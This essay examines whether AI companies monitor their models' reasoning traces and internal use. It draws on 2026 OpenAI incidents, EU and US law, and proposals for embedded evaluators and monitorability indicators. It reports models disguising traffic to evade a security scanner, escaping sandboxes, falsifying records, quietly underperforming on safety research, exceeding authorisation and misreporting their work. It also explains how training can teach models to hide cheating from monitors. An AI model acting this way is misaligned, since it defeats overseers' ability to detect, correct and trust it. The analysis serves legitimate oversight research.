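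In another task, the model found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to get them. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was sending. It wrote, both in its reasoning trace and to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner. A score obtained this way would have misled OpenAI about the model's ability, and developers rely on such scores when deciding what to train next.

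OpenAI withdrew the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. The user can then inspect the work and let it continue if the pause was a false alarm. After trying the new safeguards on a small set of tasks where the model had misbehaved, OpenAI restored limited access.

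The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. Only a timeout prevented damage, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

Roon, the OpenAI employee, thought it was a good sign for safety that the company took down "a well loved system" even though this slowed its own work. thezvi also praised the withdrawal, but objected that OpenAI had mainly got better at catching the model and had not removed its tendency to break out. Training the model to remember instructions helps if it forgot them, but forgetting can't explain what happened with the scanner, because the model wrote that it was getting around a restriction.

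OpenAI didn't apply the lesson widely enough. When it published this account on 20 July, employees had been using the restored model under the new monitor for several weeks, but the evaluations that led to its agents' attack on Hugging Face ran without a misalignment monitor. OpenAI disclosed the attack about a day after publishing the account.

### Finding faults and ending pauses

Some misbehaviour makes a model worse at its job. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles when it worked on safety research. They then gave it matched coding tasks with different descriptions. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes their finding that Astra met about 16% of the hidden marking criteria when the task appeared to be research on making models more capable, and about 10%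 when it appeared to be safety research.

Astra did more than a third less work on tasks meant to make later models safer. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had no evidence that Astra was doing this strategically. He thought it might treat such tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing them openly.

The monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment, and in most sessions the trace contained no obvious decision to do poor work. OpenAI found the problem because people noticed that the work was bad. A company that relied entirely on its monitors would probably have missed it.

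Looking can also give a company grounds to resume work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had set stricter safety and security requirements for the training environment. It restarted the run on 28 August. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. Because staff can use a model that passes, the company gains from testing it, but the people running the test may be under pressure to let it pass.

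A good result can also help sell the model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out a tension in this claim: in OpenAI's tests, Astra respected restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but its reasoning was harder to monitor. Greater respect for restrictions is much easier to advertise than reasoning that is harder to monitor.

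Publishing bad results can earn a company some trust, though even thezvi, who often credits OpenAI for its disclosures, usually follows the praise with criticism. People may also take a report of misbehaviour as a boast about how capable the model is. According to thezvi, OpenAI kept the July report off its official social media account because it was worried about this.

### What bad findings cost

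The clearest loss was the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned for October 2026 and shelved on 28 September. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

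These faults were related to an improvement in the model's persistence. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got difficult. OpenAI had to choose between this persistence and a lower risk of unauthorised action. Customers want an agent that finishes its work, but an accounting company wouldn't want one that does so by changing a test and then misreports what it did.

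The announcement came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, an awkward time to lose a flagship product. But the loss was limited because OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra had a related fault. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI may have judged this much less serious than what it found in GPT-6.1. Without comparable scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, outsiders can't tell whether the model had improved or the company had relaxed its standards.

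Findings can also stop work before a product is ready. In August, OpenAI's tests could not rule out that the first Astra model had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

A company can lose just as much from a single alert. According to Mint, OpenAI stopped the training run in the September escape about two and a half hours after the alert. It then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions. If nobody had seen the alert, OpenAI could have continued all of this work, at least until something worse happened.

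Rivals may catch up while a company pauses. OpenAI announced a pause on 18 August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that the two companies might end up with different release schedules while both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

At the end of August, Anthropic said it had paused its own higher-risk training environments for several weeks, so the difference was smaller than it had looked. But companies can't count on their rivals to pause as well. Google and Meta released new models around the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and thezvi thought this extra competition might make it harder to slow the industry down.

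### What the records can prove

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI's own reports may have revealed some of these incidents, and so given the state material for its case.

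Reasoning traces could be powerful evidence because they are mostly in plain language. A jury that might struggle with a network log would have no trouble understanding an agent that writes that an attack is outside its task and then joins in. Fifteen state attorneys general have ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from the incident. The order covers any notes the agents left for future versions of themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

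An alert like the one OpenAI received on 27 June, after which staff let the work continue, may be more damaging than the trace. Without an alert, the company could have argued that it didn't know, though a plaintiff could have replied that any careful company would have been watching. So looking away doesn't remove the legal risk, but a company may still hope that ignorance is easier to defend than failing to act on an alert.

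Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may worry about outside evaluators finding improprieties that lead to legal trouble or damage their reputation. They recommend agreeing beforehand on how to publish findings, what to redact and what to do if a court demands the material. This could reduce the fear of careless disclosure, but not the fear that evaluators will find real improprieties.

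### Would companies rather not know?

Even an honest company could prefer not to read its AI systems' reasoning. It pays for the reading and for any delay that follows a bad result, while much of the harm from an undetected fault may fall on other people.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has a serious fault. The fault would cause $1 billion of damage, and the company would bear $200 million of that. Looking for the fault costs $20 million and always finds it if it exists. Fixing it, including the delay, costs another $100 million.

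| | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Don't look | $10 million | $50 million |
| Look, and fix any fault | $25 million | $25 million |

The company saves $15 million by not looking, although looking would save $25 million overall. With these figures, looking is financially worthwhile for the company only if it thinks the chance of a fault is above 20%, but it is worthwhile for everyone together once the chance is above about 2%. If courts punish known faults more harshly than unknown ones, the company's threshold could be even higher.

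If a public failure leads the company to think the chance of a fault is 25%, not looking costs it $50 million and looking costs $45 million. It starts to monitor, even though its managers care no more about other people than before. It would also start to monitor if it had to pay for more of the damage.

Well before the Hugging Face attack, the 2025 essay *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* argued from public documents that developers left most of their internal AI use unmonitored. They were using unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests. The essay compared this to work in a laboratory that handles germs, which could harm people outside if containment failed, rather than to a car company testing a prototype on its own grounds.

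The essay asked developers at least to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on anything suspicious. It predicted that they would soon also need controls that could intervene while a model worked. At the time, the evidence that monitoring fell short was mostly the companies' silence, which is weak evidence because a company may monitor its models without announcing it. But later findings supported the essay. In early 2026 Anthropic's monitoring concentrated on Claude Code, and in July OpenAI still wasn't using its misalignment monitors on the evaluations that got out of control.

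These gaps could mean that companies prefer not to know, but they could also result from neglect. OpenAI and Anthropic later searched millions of old transcripts and published cases that outsiders were unlikely to discover, which is harder to explain if they wanted to stay ignorant. For example, few people outside OpenAI could have found out that Astra did worse work on safety research, and OpenAI gained no obvious commercial advantage by publishing this.

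Outside scrutiny explains much of what happened from August onwards, but not OpenAI's handling of the withdrawn model. When OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, courts, politicians and reporters were going to investigate anyway, and a company in that position may prefer to find the next incident itself. However, OpenAI had taken the model out of use, built a new monitor and restored access before the attack became public. Some of the model's misbehaviour had been visible on GitHub, but there had been no public outcry to pressure OpenAI to act.

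Published reports don't prove that a company is open, because nobody outside the company can count the findings it kept to itself.

### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, headlined "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches and led the drafting of the framework OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

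Robinson's complaint was mostly about when and how carefully OpenAI looks for problems. The company releases systems, finds what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. As far as he knew, he had never worked with anyone at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

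He cited the Hugging Face attack. *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that he also cited a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He thought that he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible. He also argued that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

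OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when necessary. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that the company pointed to its work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring, which it said would catch problems earlier in training. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only days before, so the claim about holding back models was true. But it said little about Robinson's argument that it should have more safeguards in place before it finds a problem.

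Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". He said practices that were good enough for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. His agreement makes it harder to dismiss Robinson as a disgruntled former employee.

Others disagreed about iterative deployment itself. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted helping spread the idea. He still thought companies should learn from experience, but objected to releasing products with known flaws when they learned nothing new from doing so. Roon called the approach "a massive success" and said that if the industry now learned it was too dangerous to go much further, it would have learned that through iterative deployment.

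The withdrawn model partly supports both sides. OpenAI learned from limited use what its tests had missed, while few people were exposed to the model. But this method depends on somebody watching, on the first failure being small enough to survive, and on the company applying the lesson elsewhere. OpenAI met the first two conditions with the withdrawn model, then ran the July evaluations without the protection it had just built.

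### Training away the warning signs

A company that finds misbehaviour will want to train it away. The quickest method is to penalise a model whenever the monitor flags its reasoning, but OpenAI's experiment showed that this can teach a model to keep cheating and stop writing about it. The company would then get fewer alerts, fewer delays and a better-looking safety report, but lose much of its ability to tell whether the model had improved.

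OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning traces in training, but discovered that it had done so by accident. If the program or model that scores each training attempt receives the trace, the score can depend on it, and training will favour traces that raise the score.

A new automated system found that this had happened in some training runs for models OpenAI had already released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, two smaller "mini" models, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The mistake did not affect GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

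That caution is justified. When OpenAI deliberately trained a model to avoid a few topics in its reasoning, its evaluations mostly missed the change, so they could easily miss a small effect from accidental grading. Fully repairing the damage would mean retraining the affected models, which is expensive, so a developer also has a financial reason to conclude that the damage was slight.

Anthropic made the same kind of mistake more than once, including with Claude Mythos Preview. These mistakes at two leading developers suggest that a policy against grading traces isn't enough without software that checks whether training follows it. OpenAI's discovery also shows that looking can reveal faults in a company's training process as well as in its models.

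Even careful training can make a monitor less useful. Suppose a model commits 100 violations, and its monitor can detect 90 of them. The company trains the model to behave better without grading its reasoning traces. This removes 81 of the detectable violations but none of the ten that the monitor can't detect. The model now commits 19 violations, and the monitor catches nine of them. Its detection rate has fallen from 90% to 47%, although neither the monitor nor the model's ability to hide violations has changed.

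Williams made a similar point about Astra's poor work on safety research, which he called an example of how misalignment might become harder to detect as developers remove its visible forms. A company that sees fewer alerts therefore needs another way to look for any remaining misalignment, such as comparing the quality of the model's work on matched tasks, as OpenAI did.

### Cheaper reasoning that nobody can read

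Developers also save money when a model generates fewer tokens, which gives them a reason to have it reason internally instead of in text. If the model can reach the same answer that way, they can sell a faster and cheaper product.

A model can do more computation without writing a longer trace if it passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times before writing the next token. Korbak and colleagues' case for monitoring relied on models having to write out long chains of reasoning, so this technique weakens it.

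OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that Astra uses this design, but some reports treat it as the established reason for the model's lower monitorability. Zurb, for instance, calls the technique opaque recurrence and describes it as a fact about the model. According to Sify, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka warns that nobody has publicly confirmed looping as the cause of the decline. He thinks the connection is much weaker than some headlines suggest, and notes that researchers have studied the technique for years.

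The decline may have other causes. OpenAI may have rewarded Astra for shorter reasoning, or general training may have given it more control over what it writes. Astra can solve fairly long maths problems without a written trace, so it can do a lot internally, but this doesn't show which design makes that possible. To reverse the decline, a developer might lengthen a model's traces by changing its training, but may have to build a different model if the design is responsible.

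Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, warned of "a race to the bottom on architectures". If one developer sells a cheaper model that reasons internally, a rival that keeps its model's reasoning readable may have to charge more or accept a smaller profit. Forkast reports that Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thinks scaling up the technique could make traces impossible to monitor. Two OpenAI researchers, Williams and Tomek Korbak, have also publicly said they are deeply concerned about Astra's decline.

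However, OpenAI also found that a monitor that sees only actions does better with Astra than with Sol, according to Forkast. This could make it easier for a company to accept less readable reasoning, since it could rely on the actions instead. But monitors with access to everything generally did worse with Astra. Watching actions is also a poor way to detect an agent that deliberately does mediocre work, because the company would need to know what good work looks like. That gets harder as the company gives its models tasks that its staff can't easily check.

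## Does any law or outside check make companies look?

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union or California expressly requires AI developers to read their models' reasoning traces. Large developers must assess serious risks, publish how they manage them and report some incidents, which is hard to do well without monitoring. Outside evaluators have started to examine safety work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but the companies let them in voluntarily.

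### Europe's rules for companies that use AI

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a company that uses a "high-risk" AI system must monitor how it works, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These duties apply to systems used on the company's own staff as well as on its customers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

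These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the rules will not cover most coding agents. The high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Article 26 would not require the accounting company to monitor the agent that repairs its invoice program, but it would require the company to monitor an agent it used to rank job applicants.

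The Act's rules on logs don't mention reasoning traces, and Article 26 only covers logs the company controls. A business that rents a closed model doesn't have the raw trace, so it could keep every required log and still be unable to find out why its agent rejected an applicant.

### Europe's rules for developers

Separate rules apply to companies that develop general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million since August 2026.

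Ansari points out that the threshold counts only the computing used in training, but a model can also gain ability by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. In his example, a model trained with a hundredth of a larger model's computing catches up with it this way. This leaves a gap for smaller developers, but it matters less for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose leading models are presumably well above the threshold.

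Ansari also cites research that found the Act applies to AI systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions. But he thinks it hasn't yet been worked out how those duties would apply to the everyday running of a model. A developer therefore can't assume that its internal agents are exempt, but it has no easy way to look up how much of their activity it should monitor.

The EU's code of practice turns the general duties into more specific steps. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused. The code lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among the emerging safety measures a developer might use. Signatories also agree, with some exceptions, to give independent evaluators access to the reasoning traces of their most capable released models.

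The code gives some outsiders a claim to read traces, but it doesn't require the developer to read any set share of them. That access would also not have covered part of the July attack on Hugging Face, because some of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of internal risk "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" (quoted in Charnock et al.).

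The developer chooses its own methods and can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. If OpenAI had committed in its framework to monitoring every evaluation, it would have risked a penalty in July. A promise of "appropriate" monitoring would have been much harder to enforce.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. One kind is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes such behaviour during evaluations designed to produce it. It's unclear whether the July attack would count, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to produce hacking, but not an escape from the sandbox or falsified records, and the exclusion may not cover those.

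The 15-day reporting period starts only when the company discovers the incident. A company that never reads its transcripts may have nothing to report, so the rule works best on companies that already monitor their models. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for developers of this size.

New York's RAISE Act broadly follows California's approach but has a shorter deadline, with incident reports due within 72 hours.

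| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Closest thing to a duty to monitor | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Begins in December 2027 or August 2028 | Monitor high-risk systems, assign human oversight and keep logs | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models | In force | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
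| California's SB 53 | In force | Manage risks from internal use and send the state summaries | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Begins on 1 January 2027 | Publish safety protocols and report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 measure, adds an outside check that the others lack. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that large developers "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance. An auditor could catch a company that isn't running the monitors it promised, but a company that promises very little could still pass. A yearly audit is also infrequent for systems that change this fast. OpenAI, for example, rebuilt much of its monitoring between August and November.

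### What the companies have promised

The developers' own frameworks are loosely worded about outside evaluation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they will use it "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it will do so "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind's 2025 framework made a more specific proposal to automatically monitor a model's written reasoning as an early safeguard against a model that might undermine human control.

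In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the largest developers, recommended that they publish tests of monitorability and prefer designs that need a written trace for long reasoning. It said other considerations might override the second recommendation. That September OpenAI, a member, released Astra, which was much less monitorable than its earlier models. Critics can cite recommendations this flexible, but the recommendations don't stop a company from releasing a better product that is harder to monitor.

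The promises became more concrete after the summer's incidents. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that his company would give outside evaluators desks, company laptops and ongoing access. Altman then said OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access too. At the end of the month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the government can't enforce it in court.

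Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions.

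Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report. Anthropic decides which tier each evaluator is in, and experts told Reuters that this raises doubts about the evaluators' independence.

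OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit research group. ITPro reports that METR will run two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will study whether models could make covert attempts to work against OpenAI and whether the existing safeguards would detect them. It will have access to flagged behaviour and records of how OpenAI intervened, so it may be able to see what happened after an alert.

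Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will check how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating. Its agreement covers only a six-week pilot, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes these terms as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to the company's internal Slack. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for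 this kind of evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Access to staff matters because some of the worst failures involved people, such as the poor communication about the agents' message board before the July attack. An evaluator who could read staff discussions might have noticed this problem, but one who could only test the monitors probably wouldn't have.

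thezvi welcomes the programme, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it, but agrees that it falls short of what Altman pledged. He notes that OpenAI presents it as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord and doesn't mention the stronger promise from September. Still, METR will examine the monitoring of a training run that is probably among OpenAI's riskiest work, and no law required OpenAI to allow that.

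### What an evaluator inside the company should inspect

Charnock and colleagues wrote in September that such evaluators should examine three parts of a developer's internal AI use: its monitoring of agents, the security controls that limit what agents can reach, and the alignment of the models.

To assess monitoring, the evaluators would first check its coverage. They would send test activity through the live system to see whether the monitors pick it up, and check the rules that decide which work gets a strong monitor, a weak one or none. They would also test whether an agent could cause its own activity to go unread. A company's own coverage figure can't replace these tests, because it can be accurate for one category of work without covering another. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic was unmonitored, yet the July evaluations ran without its misalignment monitors.

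The evaluators would then measure accuracy by checking the developer's reported detection rates, trying to get harmful behaviour past the monitors, and reading a sample of flagged cases to see how many were false alarms. They would also check whether the monitors can read the agents' reasoning and how much this helps. In METR's own tests, access to reasoning raised the average detection rate from 52% to 80%. The evaluators would need to repeat this comparison for each new model, because access to reasoning made monitors worse in the Astra and Mythos 5 cases.

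To assess escalation, the steps between a flag and a decision, the evaluators would check how many flagged cases later filters discard, how long the rest wait, and whether anyone acts in time to affect a training run. Companies themselves seem to know little about this. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't extensively evaluated the stages where software summarises flagged cases and people review them, and that it sometimes changes its filters without checking whether they now miss more. METR's account of its spring review at Anthropic doesn't mention any test of escalation either.

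Evaluators would also test whether agents can break out of their sandboxes or obtain passwords, data and computing power they don't need. These tests don't depend on monitors, so they are useful when a monitor fails.

To assess alignment, they would study versions of a model saved during training, including their reasoning traces, because the final version may no longer show a problem that was visible earlier. During part of OpenAI's o3 training, for example, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. Anthropic's automatic tests found no severe misalignment in a model it calls Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

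Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, because companies change their models and monitors so often that a finding can soon be out of date. They compare it with nuclear power in the United States, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and a named senior employee would have to respond. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and to a government only if everything else had failed.

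The next table compares the proposal with what the companies have agreed to so far.

| | Charnock and colleagues' proposal | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | The same as employees who do similar work | Roughly the same as risk assessors, without customer data or model designs | Selected resources for each assessment |
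| Contact with staff | Interviews, meetings and internal messages | Similar to an employee's | Limited, with no access to Slack according to Von Arx |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly | No approval needed, but narrow redactions allowed | Public reports planned |

Developers' main objections are the risk to trade secrets, the legal danger and the cost. An evaluator who works in the office may overhear things unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and making them wait before they can join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. An evaluator under such a rule could be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to move to a rival straight away.

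The legal danger is harder to remove. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an evaluator's notes could end up in court in the same way. While assessments remain voluntary, only the companies that allow them take on this risk. Charnock and colleagues accept that this could discourage developers from taking part. It's a good argument for making the assessments compulsory, since a legal duty would expose every large developer to the same risk.

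Evaluators are also scarce. METR is now working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other organisations could do the same job. Assessing every large developer continuously would require many more qualified people who are willing to accept limits on where they could work next.

### Publishing how readable the reasoning is

Evaluators inside a company can find faults that outsiders would never see, but they are expensive and depend on the company's cooperation. As a cheaper option, Davies and Bearman propose that every developer regularly publish the same five kinds of information about its models' reasoning traces. Each kind corresponds to a condition that must hold for trace monitoring to work.

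| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Access and design | Raw traces and relevant details of the model's basic design, for qualified outsiders | Does the model still need a written trace for complex reasoning? |
| Naturalness | An average readability score from 0 to 4 | Can a person follow the text? |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests, before and after the later stages of training | Does the text reflect how the model reached its answer? |
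| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss in tests | Does the monitor catch what it should? |
| Uplift | Results for monitors that see only actions, only the trace, or both | Does reading the trace help? |

An AI model would assign the naturalness scores after people had checked that its ratings agreed with theirs. The score covers only how easy the text is to follow, so a trace could get a 4 and still be wrong or dishonest. The developer would run several faithfulness tests, since no single one detects every way a trace can misrepresent the computation.

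Uplift is the most useful of the five for a company deciding whether its monitors should read traces. It was 35 percentage points in OpenAI's 2025 training run and minus 32 in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, where the monitor did worse with the trace. Averaging the two gives 1.5 points, which would make the trace look as if it hardly mattered. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to publish the result for each scenario alongside the overall score, and to include a scenario where the agent's reasoning is biased.

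They chose the five from a list of 21 candidates, which they scored from 1 to 5 on qualities such as informativeness and whether an outsider could verify it. They describe the rankings as indicative, since the scores are partly their own judgement. Access to raw traces scored highest, with 22 out of 25. The question of whether the developer had trained against the traces got full marks for informativeness but only 12 overall, because outsiders can't verify the answer and companies consider it very sensitive.

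OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally trained against traces, and the five indicators would reveal such training only if it had a measurable effect. Tests can miss a small effect, so a developer could publish good scores for a model whose traces had become less reliable.

Davies and Bearman's proposal also leaves out coverage, or which activity the monitors check. In July, OpenAI could have published excellent results on all five indicators even though its monitors were switched off for the evaluations that went wrong. The indicators therefore can't replace evaluators who check the live system. The two proposals complement each other well, and Davies and Bearman want embedded evaluators to use their deeper access to repeat the comparison of developers.

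### Would publication change what companies do?

Davies and Bearman expect publication to help in two ways. Researchers and governments could see monitorability decline before it caused a serious failure. Developers would also have more reason to preserve it, partly to protect their reputations and partly because each could see whether its rivals were preserving it too. A company might accept a slightly slower or more expensive model to keep its reasoning readable if it knew that its competitors were doing the same.

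Astra is the best test of this argument so far, and the result is mixed. OpenAI disclosed that the model was harder to monitor but released it anyway. US Senator Chris Van Hollen was among those who pressed Altman about the model. Davies and Bearman conclude that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough. The criticism also fell on a company that had published its results, so rivals could learn that it's safer to publish less. If every developer had to publish the same information, keeping quiet would no longer be an advantage.

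Davies and Bearman rated OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as already fully reporting uplift and partly reporting the other four indicators. They take this as evidence that reporting all five is feasible. It's good evidence for uplift but weaker for the other four, because the parts the companies leave out may be the expensive or embarrassing ones.

A company could also game the scores by choosing easy tests or training its models to do well on known ones. Davies and Bearman try to limit this by specifying what developers should report and leaving the choice of test open. They also hope that suspicious results would stand out, such as a model scoring very well on faithfulness while monitors miss much of its misbehaviour. But letting each company pick its own test makes results hard to compare and still allows it to choose an easy one. Regulators could require one common test for comparison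 and let evaluators run others the developer hasn't seen.

Security is less of an obstacle here, because only qualified outsiders would receive raw traces and design details. But even limited sharing can be difficult, as METR's access at Anthropic shows. That access doesn't normally include information about a model's design, though Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to share such information if it were highly relevant to a risk assessment. METR could therefore read a model's traces but not know how much reasoning the model can do without writing anything down.

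Reporting the results should take only modest extra work, since developers already publish long safety reports with each release. But running the faithfulness tests would take more work than producing a single score, especially if a company has to test several versions of a model in several subjects. Davies and Bearman suggest publishing the results every quarter or with each new model.

Others want developers to justify a decline in monitorability as well as report it. Ryan Greenblatt and two co-authors have proposed that developers publish a policy on which model designs could make monitoring harder and what evidence would show that a new design doesn't. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind go further, arguing that a developer that moves away from written reasoning should have to show that its model is still as easy to monitor. They also suggest that regulation might be needed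 to preserve designs that keep reasoning visible. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI would have had to show under such a rule that the model was still as easy to monitor, and its own test results suggest that it couldn't have.
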